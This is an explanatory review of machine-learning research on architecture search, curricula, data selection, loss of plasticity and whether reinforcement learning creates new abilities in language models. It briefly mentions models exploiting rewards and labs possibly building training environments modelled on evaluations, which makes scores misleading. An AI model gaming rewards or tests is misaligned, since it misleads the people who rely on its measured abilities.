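Liu and colleagues also ran a search that rewarded only text prediction. It found a design that was much better at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse than GDN2 on common-sense questions. Architecture search, like gradient descent, improves what its score measures, but may not improve other abilities.

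### An agent that stopped making progress

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent for ten weeks as it tried to improve an unusual image network, whose attention could compare a picture's features but not its regions. The work covered about 100 ideas and 2,400 GPU-hours.

The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.7% to 96.6%. Its first accepted idea, adding the small network that follows attention in every ordinary transformer, supplied 79.5% of that gain. The whole network also grew from 1.7 million weights to 5.8 million during the search. Progress plateaued after 13 ideas, and only six of the next 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 points each.

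People ended the plateau by giving the agent access to research papers and encouraging it to change the code as well as the settings. They did both at once, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. The agent's next 21 or so ideas were mostly code changes, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points.

On ImageNet the agent got stuck again. It tried 18 ideas and kept two, for a total gain of 0.26 points. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should try a fundamentally different kind of design, but then proposed another variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of this on their own rule, which kept a change only if it improved the score immediately. Under that rule the search had the same weakness as gradient descent, because it could not pass through worse designs to reach a better one.

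### What can structure do without trained weights?

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched over architectures without training the weights. They gave every connection in a network the same randomly drawn weight and scored the architecture by its average performance over many draws. The search found small networks that could perform several simulated control tasks, such as balancing and driving, without training. Any skill in these networks comes from how the units are connected and what each unit computes.

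These networks reached about 92% accuracy on handwritten digits, according to *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). That is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but a very simple classifier with trained weights does about as well. The method also failed when each connection had its own random weight. So a search can store a modest skill in a network's structure, much as a genome can, but training weights is a far more efficient way to store a large one.

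### Small networks that loop

Structure can help more when it gives a network extra steps of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can do in one pass. The Tiny Recursive Model from *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) has only 7 million weights and applies the same two layers many times. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes six times and the answer once, and does this three times per round, so each round is equivalent to 42 layers. It runs up to 16 rounds.

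The model solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% in the second, more than several much larger language models from 2025 solved. After training on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, it solved 87% of new ones, compared with 55% for an earlier looping model, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

How these networks are trained matters as much as their architecture. When Jolicoeur-Martineau computed the gradient only through the last step of the loop, the Tiny Recursive Model's Sudoku score fell from 87% to 56% with the same architecture. An ARC Prize analysis of the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model found that correcting the answer after every round raised its ARC score from 19% to 39%. The model's hierarchy, two networks that run at different speeds, added about three points.

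It is also unclear how general such a model is. It learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, which it looks up by the puzzle's identity, and it trains on many altered copies of the puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines whether the score reflects general reasoning or a mixture of preparation for this collection of puzzles and extra computation at test time. Answering a question in English or playing a game from ARC-AGI-3 would require building and training another version of the model.

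BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million weights from the AI company Pathway, also reasons by updating numbers in a loop instead of writing tokens. It can run the loop more times on a hard puzzle without using more memory. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, it solved almost 30% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. A small OpenAI model did slightly better at about 11 times the cost. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, replicated the result. However, *BDH-CQ* (2026) states that the score comes from a larger system, which also transforms the puzzles and ranks candidate answers. Many models score far higher, so the achievement so far is a low cost on one kind of puzzle. Pathway plans to build a general language model on the same design, which would be a much better test of it.

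### How much progress has come from architecture?

Researchers measure progress in training methods by the computation saved. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, its gain is 10×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of algorithmic progress by retraining small models with individual improvements removed. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017, which read a text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a moderate loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Because the gap grows with scale, they extrapolated a 352-fold gain at 2023 computing budgets.

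Better balancing of network size against the amount of data gave another 3.7×, and all the other changes counted gave 2.6×. Together with the gain from moving to the transformer, these multiply to about 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the move to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. Most later changes to the transformer's parts saved less than half the computation each, and together they left the rate of improvement with scale almost unchanged.

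The 352× figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend more than 100,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer and the rebalancing still got most of the credit when they changed the gap between the two trends by 25% in either direction, but this test doesn't cover a trend that bends.

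Since 2019, when the transformer was already standard, architecture has mattered much less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer recipes reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and the newer data by a factor of 12. The recipes include better optimisers and training schedules, so architecture alone contributed less than 3.7×. Their models were small, and they think the comparison undervalues work on models, much of which made it possible to train very large networks.

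Scale matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that scaling alone would have raised benchmark scores among the leading models by more than they actually rose, and that other factors offset part of the gain.

These studies attribute a very large gain to one architectural change, the transformer, which people designed without an automated search. No developer could have spent 352 times as much to train an LSTM to the same level, so a gain of that size can make new abilities possible as well as save money. Automated search has produced much smaller gains.

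### Efficiency or breadth?

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared transformers with several linear designs by training 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one to two trillion tokens each. One change to the transformer, the Canon layer, mixes each token's numbers directly with those of the three tokens before it and adds at most 0.15% to the number of weights. With it, the largest model needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. An evolutionary search had added a similar component to the transformer in 2021.

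With Canon layers, the simplest linear design matched a version of Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2. Allen-Zhu suspects that the extra machinery in more elaborate designs does little more than mix neighbouring tokens. Something similar may have happened when Xu and colleagues applied ASI-ARCH's design rules to other linear networks. The same simple design gained 2.05 points and Mamba2 only 0.35. They attribute its larger gain to its similarity to DeltaNet, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

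Standard benchmarks can also miss a loss of breadth. The linear models in Allen-Zhu's experiments matched or beat transformers on an average of 13 such benchmarks, but every linear model was worse than a transformer of the same size at finding a person's birth year in a 500-token text. ASI-ARCH scored its designs on standard benchmarks, so it could have kept a design with this weakness without anyone noticing. The search by Liu and colleagues guarded against this better by including retrieval in the score.

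Estimates that use little compute may also miss large gains. In networks of 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers could not be distinguished from noise. ASI-ARCH first screened designs using networks 65 times smaller and 100 times less text. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was also much smaller at small scale. A search that tests only small networks may therefore discard a design that would be far better at full size, so the modest results to date are only weak evidence that no such design exists.

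On present evidence, automated search has mainly made networks somewhat more efficient at a given score. Where it produced a large gain, as on the tiled photographs, the gain was on one narrow task. The clearest sign that architecture doesn't limit breadth comes from another of Allen-Zhu's tests. The model reads the birth years of three people, then three sentences that each say a new person was born in the same year as one of them. It must then work out the birth year of one of the new people. None of the 64 models, whatever their architecture, reliably beat guessing, which scores 33%. The 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text came first. Allen-Zhu recommends changing the data by including simple reasoning examples of this kind early in pretraining.

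## What does choosing and ordering the data add?

Putting simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, as Allen-Zhu recommends, adds examples that ordinary web text lacks and fixes when the network sees them. A developer can also choose the next examples based on the network's progress. Researchers call any such plan a curriculum. There is strong evidence that the choice of examples matters, but much weaker evidence that their order does.

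### Easier parities first

Gradient descent struggles with hidden parity because, on random strings, a partly correct set of positions scores no better than a wrong one. On strings with very few ones, a partly correct set does score better. For example, suppose the strings have 100 bits, the hidden set has 20 positions, and each bit has a one in 40 chance of being 1. Some strings then contain a single 1, and the label of each such string shows whether the position of its 1 is in the hidden set.

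The signal also survives averaging, as gradient descent requires. The label is 1 in 69% of strings with a 1 at a given hidden position, compared with 32% of strings with a 1 at any other given position. A batch of 1,000 strings has about 25 ones at each position, enough to tell most hidden positions from the rest. But the bias must be strong. If a quarter of the bits are ones, the two rates differ by about one part in a million.

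Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, built a curriculum on this signal. A network that trains only on strings with few ones fails on ordinary strings, because it has trained on hardly any with about 50 ones. They therefore switched to ordinary strings once the network had learned the easy strings. With 100 hidden units, it learned the 20-position parity in 16,000 epochs. The same network trained on ordinary strings from the start was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

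They also proved that with this curriculum, the number of computations grows only as a fixed power of the string length *n*, even for large hidden sets. Without a curriculum, the power grows with the size *k* of the hidden set. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their best bound is *n*³*k*⁸ computations, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ in this example, compared with 10⁴⁰ for *n*ᵏ. That bound uses an unusual loss. For a more standard loss they proved only a bound of *n*¹⁹, or 10³⁸, which is not much smaller than *n*ᵏ here but would be far smaller for larger hidden sets.

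Starting with easy strings can also teach the network the wrong positions. This happens with a function that Cornacchia and Mossel describe, which applies one hidden set to strings on one side of a threshold number of ones and a completely different set to the others. They proved that every curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this type. They conjecture that changing the strings gradually would work.

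This curriculum requires someone to produce correctly labelled easy strings on demand. With a fixed dataset, a developer can only reorder the existing strings. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies that case with a dataset containing a small share of easy strings. In random order, the ordinary strings in each batch obscure the signal from the easy ones. Training on the easy strings first takes about *n* steps. Random order takes at least about *n*² steps if the easy strings are rarer than one in *n*⁴ and the hidden set has six or more positions.

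For 100 bits, that means about 100 steps compared with 10,000. The proof covers a slightly noisy form of gradient descent with batches of at least about *n*⁸ examples, or 10¹⁶ for 100 bits. It shows that order alone can matter, though batches that large are impractical. There was also a gap in the paper's experiments, which used more ordinary conditions. The proved gain from reordering is still far smaller than the gain from adding easy strings.

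### Examples that are too hard for the network

More varied data usually favour the general rule over a shortcut, but a network can also learn a shortcut from examples that exceed its abilities. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to decide which points in a graph are connected by a path. The training graphs had 20 points joined by random links. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they almost never got the whole graph right when it consisted of two separate chains of ten points.

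Depth does not explain the failure. Ye and colleagues proved that each layer of a simplified transformer triples the number of links the network can follow. One layer covers paths of up to 3 links, and two layers cover up to 9. The longest path in a chain of ten points has 9 links, so a two-layer network could have handled the chains.

The model had instead learned to call two points connected if both have many links. This shortcut is usually right in random graphs, but it fails when a graph has two separate clusters and every point is linked to all the others in its own cluster.

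The network learned this shortcut from some of its training graphs. If two points are 12 links apart, a two-layer network cannot follow the path between them, yet the right answer is still "connected". The network can lower its loss on that pair only by relying more on the number of links. Graphs in separate pieces have the opposite effect, because there the shortcut predicts "connected" for points that have no path between them. The mix of graphs determines whether training strengthens or weakens the shortcut.

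When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with paths longer than 9 links, the same kind of transformer learned to follow links and could handle the separate chains. A few graphs with longer paths did no harm. A one-layer model, which can follow 3 links, did best when the longest training paths had exactly 3. With a limit of 2, it did not generalize to longer paths, and with a limit of 4, it struggled on both short and longer chains.

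The proofs assume that weights are never negative and that the structure treats all points alike, but ordinary two-layer transformers also had the limit of 9 links. The right training data therefore depend on the architecture, and a developer who adds layers may need harder examples.

### A few long examples or many short ones?

Harder examples help when the network can represent the rule they follow. Consider a network that must report whether a string contains all 15 letters of a small alphabet. Only about three in a million random 15-letter strings do, so almost none of the examples in a training set of such strings are positive. Among random 45-letter strings, nearly half contain all 15.

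In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) turned this observation into a bound for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits and use no position information. The learner is guess-and-check, which Chiang and colleagues compared with gradient descent. For any such learner and target, there is a length *C* such that if the two agree on every string up to length *C*, they agree on all strings. The limit on digits makes this possible, since no general method can compute such a length for more precise transformers.

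If the letters are random and the alphabet has *s* of them, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

1 / (*N* × *a*)

where *N* is the number of training strings and *a* is the chance of at least *C* successes in *K* tries, each with a success rate of 1/*s*. *K* is the training length. With two letters and *C* = 10, the numbers are:

| Training length | *a* | Strings needed, compared with length 40 |
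|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee with any number |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 1,000 times as many |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 times as many |
| 40 | 99.97% | the same |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings about 600-fold and the total number of letters about 300-fold. Doubling it again cuts the number of strings by less than half, so the total number of letters goes up. By the same bound, a near-optimal length is roughly *s* × *C*.

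Henry and colleagues then trained transformers in the normal way on three families of task, including the alphabet task, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. With the same total amount of text, training on longer strings often worked better than training on a larger number of short ones, as the theory predicts. But their bounds contain very large constants, and developers cannot yet use them to choose the right string length for a real model.

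Their advice fits the graph results because it assumes the network can represent the rule at every length. The two-layer transformer could not follow a path of 12 links, so training on longer paths only taught it to guess.

### Does order matter in ordinary training?

Most real datasets have no equivalent of strings with a single 1, and the case for ordering those datasets is weak. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers. They estimated each picture's difficulty by how reliably networks that hadn't trained on it classified it. Training started with part of the dataset and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, with easy pictures first, hard pictures first, or in random order.

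With a normal amount of training, none of these schedules did significantly better than ordinary training. Many beat the average ordinary run, but by chance so did the best of an equally large set of ordinary runs. Ordinarily trained networks already learn pictures in a fairly consistent order, and starting with easy pictures did not change that order. A curriculum may therefore have little to add. Starting with hard pictures made networks learn them sooner but did not improve the final result.

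Starting with easy pictures did help when training was very short, with a tenth or a fiftieth of the usual steps, and when the researchers scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. But with 20% or 60% of the labels scrambled, the best schedule never used the mislabelled pictures, so that gain came from choosing data, even though the experiment was about order.

*The Order Is The Message* (2026) objects that Wu and colleagues shuffled the pictures within each stage, which could hide the benefit of a consistent sequence. The paper reports that putting the same examples in one fixed, structured order removed "grokking", the long delay between when some networks memorise their training data and when they generalise. This suggests that order can matter a great deal on a task with a clean mathematical solution, but it is weak evidence about web text.

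Language models are in some ways better suited to data ordering, because they usually see each text only once and much of the text is poor. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the same texts by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs.

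Sorting the training data had mixed effects. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, but not in the largest of these models. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" by about 14 points. The smaller models got worse late in training when the data was in random order, and sorting largely prevented this. The differences between orderings shrank as the models grew, and a further test on a model with a billion weights followed the same trend.

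Sorting also changed which sources the models saw at each stage. Sorting by frequency, for example, put code early and general web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the source. The review *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds a similar weakness in other studies, which seldom separate the effect of the order of examples from that of the momentum an optimiser carries over from earlier examples.

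### Choosing text for language models

Choosing the text has a much larger effect. In the comparison by Patel and Han, newer text collections cut the computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and colleagues, isolated one part of choosing the text, the filter that decides which web pages to keep, by fixing the network and training code and varying the data.

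Their best filter was a small classifier that kept the 10% of documents most similar to example instructions and highly rated explanations from Reddit. A model with 7 billion weights trained on their final collection scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model with fully open data, using 40% less computation. The filter selects text that explains things and answers questions, which is also what MMLU tests, so the gain on other abilities may be smaller.

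Large developers combine selection with some ordering. Elgaar and Amiri note that Meta changed the mix of sources during Llama 3's pretraining, and that the open OLMo 2 model finished with a shorter stage containing more high-quality text. These changes affect which data the model is trained on as well as the order, so they do not contradict the weak results for sorting.

The BabyLM challenge limits the number of training words, so it tests whether a curriculum can make up for scarce data. In the first year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), some form of curriculum was the most popular approach, tried by 13 teams (42%), but with one exception these models did not tend to score well. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) credits the best results to new architectures, training objectives and ways of building the dataset.

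*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were again the most popular approach in the third year, but the winners again used other methods. One winner did adapt its training to the model, hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict and having it fill them in. It scored 58.3 on language tasks, compared with 57.3 for the best baseline, but matched human behaviour less well than a plain GPT-2 did.

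A new track that year let a larger model teach the small one. In the winning entry, the student continued a story and the teacher marked the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. That entry scored 54.4, compared with 63.0 for the best baseline trained on 100 million words without a teacher. The organisers concluded that teaching by interaction was not yet as effective as training on natural text, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) no longer has a separate track for it. A curriculum did better in Chinese, where *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) counts a compact model trained with one among its top submissions.

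### Tasks at the edge of an agent's ability

Adapting the data to the learner has worked better where a program can generate new tasks without limit, as is common in reinforcement learning, for example when an agent learns to find its way through mazes. The agent learns nothing from the reward on tasks it always fails, and has little left to learn from tasks it always solves. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01 or 0.99. By this measure, the most informative tasks are those the agent solves about half the time.

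A program that designs tasks, such as mazes, would make impossible ones if it were rewarded for the agent's failures. Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues avoided this in 2020 with a method called PAIRED. It trains a second agent as the designer's ally and rewards the designer by how much higher the ally scores than the main agent, a gap known as the regret. If the ally reaches the goal in six of ten attempts and the main agent in two, the regret is 0.4. Both agents score zero on an impossible maze and full marks on a trivial one, so the regret is zero in either case. The designer gets the most reward from mazes that are solvable but still too hard for the main agent.

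They proved that if the three programs reach a point where none can gain by changing alone, the main agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret over all the mazes the designer can build. Nothing guarantees that training will reach such a point. In their experiments, the mazes became more complex over time, and the main agent handled unfamiliar mazes better than agents trained on random mazes.

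DeepMind's AdA (2023) used a simpler rule on a much larger scale. A program generated tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds with varied layouts, objects and rules. One version kept a task if the agent scored neither too well nor too badly on it and if doing nothing earned a low score. The agent carried its memory from one attempt to the next, so it could learn a task in context. It worked out what to do on new, human-written tasks within minutes, about as quickly as human players. But the test tasks came from the same kind of world, and people had designed the space of possible tasks.

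In 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues showed that the common estimates of regret tracked how often the agent succeeded rather than regret itself, so much of the training went into levels the agent had already mastered. Choosing levels by *p*(1 − *p*) instead, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a level, did better on mazes and on a simulated robot navigation task.

### Are labs training for breadth or for the tests?

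Language model developers now build RL environments too, such as programming projects with automatic tests or simulated office software. Their choice of which ones to build can make a model's scores misleading.

Sutskever told Patel he has heard that every company has a team producing new environments. He suspects that these teams, probably without meaning to, "take inspiration from the evals", the tests they want the next model to look good on. Together with poor generalisation, this would explain why models in late 2025 did very well on hard tests yet sometimes alternated between the same two bugs when a user asked for a fix.

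Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because that student needed so little practice to do well. He says models are like the first student, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

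Amodei describes a different aim. When Patel asked why labs teach models to use particular programs if the models can already learn on the fly, Amodei replied, speaking only for Anthropic, that "the goal is not to teach the model every possible skill". He wants enough varied environments for the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did when trained on broader text.

Both could be right, because Amodei describes what a lab intends and Sutskever describes an effect that can occur without anyone intending it. They disagree more sharply about whether adding environments produces general ability. The regression experiment shows that a network can switch from memorising tasks to learning the general rule once its training includes enough different tasks. It does not show how many environments a language model needs, or whether the tasks that labs choose are varied in the ways that matter.

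The models' uneven gains on ARC-AGI-3 and Witness fit either explanation. Outsiders could tell the two apart if labs published which environments they had built before a test's release, but labs rarely do.

The DataComp-LM results show that discarding nine-tenths of a web crawl can be better than using it all. So Sutskever also draws too sharp a contrast between RL and pretraining when he says that pretraining developers did not have to think hard about their data because they used everything.

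### What changing the data costs

A curriculum works only if the network can still learn when new data arrive. After many changes in the data, standard training gradually destroys this ability, which researchers call plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity learns new tasks badly, which is different from forgetting how to do old ones.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early in the series to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly what a network with no hidden layers achieves.

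In another test, a network learned 5 classes of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a fresh network trained on the same classes, because what it had already learned helped. By 100 classes, its accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower than the fresh network's.

They found that the networks' weights grew large, which makes learning slower and less stable. The units in a layer also responded more and more alike. Some units died, meaning they returned zero for every input. The slope for a dead unit's weights is also zero, so gradient descent can't revive it. Random starting weights supply a variety of active units with small weights, and training uses up this variety without replacing it.

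Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps adding variety. It gives each unit a usefulness score, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often it replaces one of the lowest-scoring units with a new one. The new unit has random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding it doesn't immediately change the network's output. If the unit's output helps, gradient descent increases its outgoing weights. The method protects each new unit for a while because its score starts at zero and it would otherwise be replaced next.

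In the test with 100 classes, replacing only about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512 was enough to prevent almost all the loss of plasticity. Two simpler methods, penalising large weights and regularly adding a little noise to all the weights, also helped, though less reliably.

This method adds selection to gradient descent. Plain gradient descent keeps no reserve of variants, while this method keeps the useful units within a single network and replaces the rest with new random ones. But people wrote the rule that scores usefulness, and it can give too low a score to a unit that matters only on rare inputs. The method also doesn't stop a network from forgetting old tasks.

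Dohare and colleagues used networks far smaller than current language models and changed the data up to thousands of times, while a language model goes through only a few stages of training. Loss of plasticity may therefore matter little for today's training runs, but it would matter a great deal for a system that kept updating its weights over years of use.

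## Does training on reward create new abilities?

In a curriculum, people or a program must choose the examples. In RL, people choose the problems and the reward, but the model writes the answers it learns from, so its training data change as the model changes. Researchers disagree about whether this process can teach a model to do something new or only makes it give its best answers more often.

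### Learning from one's own attempts

The basic method, called policy gradient, repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Backpropagation computes how each weight would have to change to make a given attempt more likely.
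4. The weights move in that direction, in proportion to the score.

As a formula, this is

new weights = old weights + step size × reward × gradient of log(probability of the attempt)

The program that marks the answers isn't differentiable, but training on reward only needs the gradient of the model's probabilities.

Suppose a single weight *w* sets the probability *p* that a model gives the right answer instead of a wrong one. If *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), the slope of log *p* is 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.01, each right attempt raises the weight by 0.99 times the step size, but only one attempt in 100 is right, so the average increase is about 0.01 times the step size. Training on the right answer every time, as in pretraining, would raise the weight by 0.99 times the step size at each step. Learning from reward is therefore slower by a factor of 1/*p*, which is 100 here and a million if the model succeeds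 once in a million attempts.

A higher *p* also produces more right answers in the next round, so while *p* is small, it grows at a rate roughly equal to its square. It stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly, as in hidden parity. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models rewarded for producing one exact line from a film. A model that initially produced the line 3.5% of the time made no visible progress for 40 steps and then reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced the line stayed at zero.

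Many labs use a refinement called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time.

### How many attempts does a solution take?

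Researchers measure what a model can reach with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so its pass@64 (the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds) is about 73%. If its success rate is one in a million, pass@64 is about 0.006%, and 100,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success to reward.

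RL can raise a model's pass@*k* at small *k* and lower it at large *k*. Suppose a base model (one with no RL) solves each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts. After RL, it solves 50 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the others. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but its average pass@64 falls from 73% to 50%.

If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, we would expect pass@k to rise at small *k* and hardly change at large *k*. If RL adds new solutions, pass@k should also rise at large *k*. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) say that training elicits an ability if the model could already produce the behaviour within a practical number of attempts, and creates one if it brings the behaviour within reach. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts are practical. A solution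 that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach with 100 attempts but within reach with a million.

### The case that reward only selects

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did much better than their base models when both had a few attempts, but that the base models often caught up when both had many. Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), using a model with 4 billion weights and 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

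| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Luck may explain part of the base model's recovery. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each. The base model's answers were more varied than the RL model's, which makes correct guesses more likely. Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues checked a sample of successful attempts for valid reasoning, so guessing is unlikely to account for the whole effect in their study.

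In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 grade-school problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. When the base model sampled tokens instead, it solved 23.5% of these problems on a single attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. This is weak evidence about hard problems, because the base model could already solve these nearly one time in four.

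In another experiment by Du and colleagues, much of the gain from short RL training came from better formatting. The reward required the model to put its answer inside particular markers. Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. A longer run of 2,000 steps did improve the reasoning, raising the share of correct answers from 30.0% to 40.8%.

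They also tested in-context learning by giving a base model a few worked examples in its prompt, without any RL. The examples raised its score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that RL achieved. On harder problems, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the 61.4% after RL.

RL can also select among whole methods. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic with 11 numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations. Others gave the operations and the result, and asked for the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then doubling gives 4, working backwards means halving 4 to get 2, then subtracting 3, which wraps around to 10.

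Working forwards suits problems of the first type, and working backwards suits the second. Models that had learned only one method from worked examples levelled off at 50% to 60% on longer problems, however much RL they received. A model that had learned both, but initially chose between them at random, reached at least 95%, mainly because RL taught it which method to use for which problem. The researchers saw no new method emerge, but RL made the existing methods more reliable when the RL training problems were longer than those in the worked examples.

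Li and Liu give a theoretical reason to expect selection. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its base version, to keep its language fluent and stop it from exploiting the reward. With such a penalty, the ideal outcome of RL is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose *β* is 0.1, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. An answer with an old probability of one in 1,000 then rises to 96%, but one at one in a million rises only to 2%. An answer at exactly zero stays there. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, however, so the practical question is whether training ever samples it.

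### When the right answer never appears

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a setting where each prompt has exactly one right response of *N* tokens, with *k* options for each token. The reward is 1 for the complete right response and 0 for anything else. The paper proves that if the base model gives the right response with probability *α*, the number of responses that training has to score grows roughly in proportion to 1/*α*. If the base model does no better than guessing, that number can grow as *k*ᴺ.

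Feedback on each part of an answer makes the search far easier, as keeping each correct letter did in Arthur's example of guessing a phrase. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove this for a reward after every token. If an answer has *N* tokens with *k* options each, the number of scored answers grows with *N* × *k* instead of *k*ᴺ. With 20 tokens and ten options each, *N* × *k* is 200 and *k*ᴺ is 10²⁰.

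The base model barrier is an obstacle to improving a pretrained model through reward alone. Pretraining on a given number of examples leaves some error, and reducing that error much further using only rewards for complete answers can take exponentially many attempts. This is provably unavoidable in some cases, whatever the pretraining method, because some tasks leave any model trained on that many examples guessing on the hardest prompts.

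These are worst-case results for models that adjust only their last layer. A real mathematics problem also has many acceptable solutions in many wordings, so the chance of finding one is much higher than that of finding a single fixed text. Still, the theorem shows that a larger model or a better RL algorithm cannot always make up for a missing signal.

### Evidence for new abilities

*KARL* (2026) describes how Databricks, a data company, used RL to train a model that answers questions by searching large collections of documents. On a biomedical report-writing task, the best score among *k* attempts rose with every round of training, for every *k* tested. After three rounds, the model's best of two attempts beat the base model's best of 16. Databricks concluded that RL had done more than make the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

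However, the test stopped at 16 attempts. In the AIME results above, the RL-trained model's lead at 16 attempts disappeared only at 256. The reports also earned partial credit for each fact they included, so a higher best score may mean a more complete report rather than a newly solved problem.

Databricks also examined questions that the base model had failed to answer in 16 attempts. After RL on other questions, the model answered 37.2% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Some of these successes would occur without training. If the base model's success rate on a question is 5%, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 16. A fair comparison would measure how many of these questions the base model answers in a second set of attempts.

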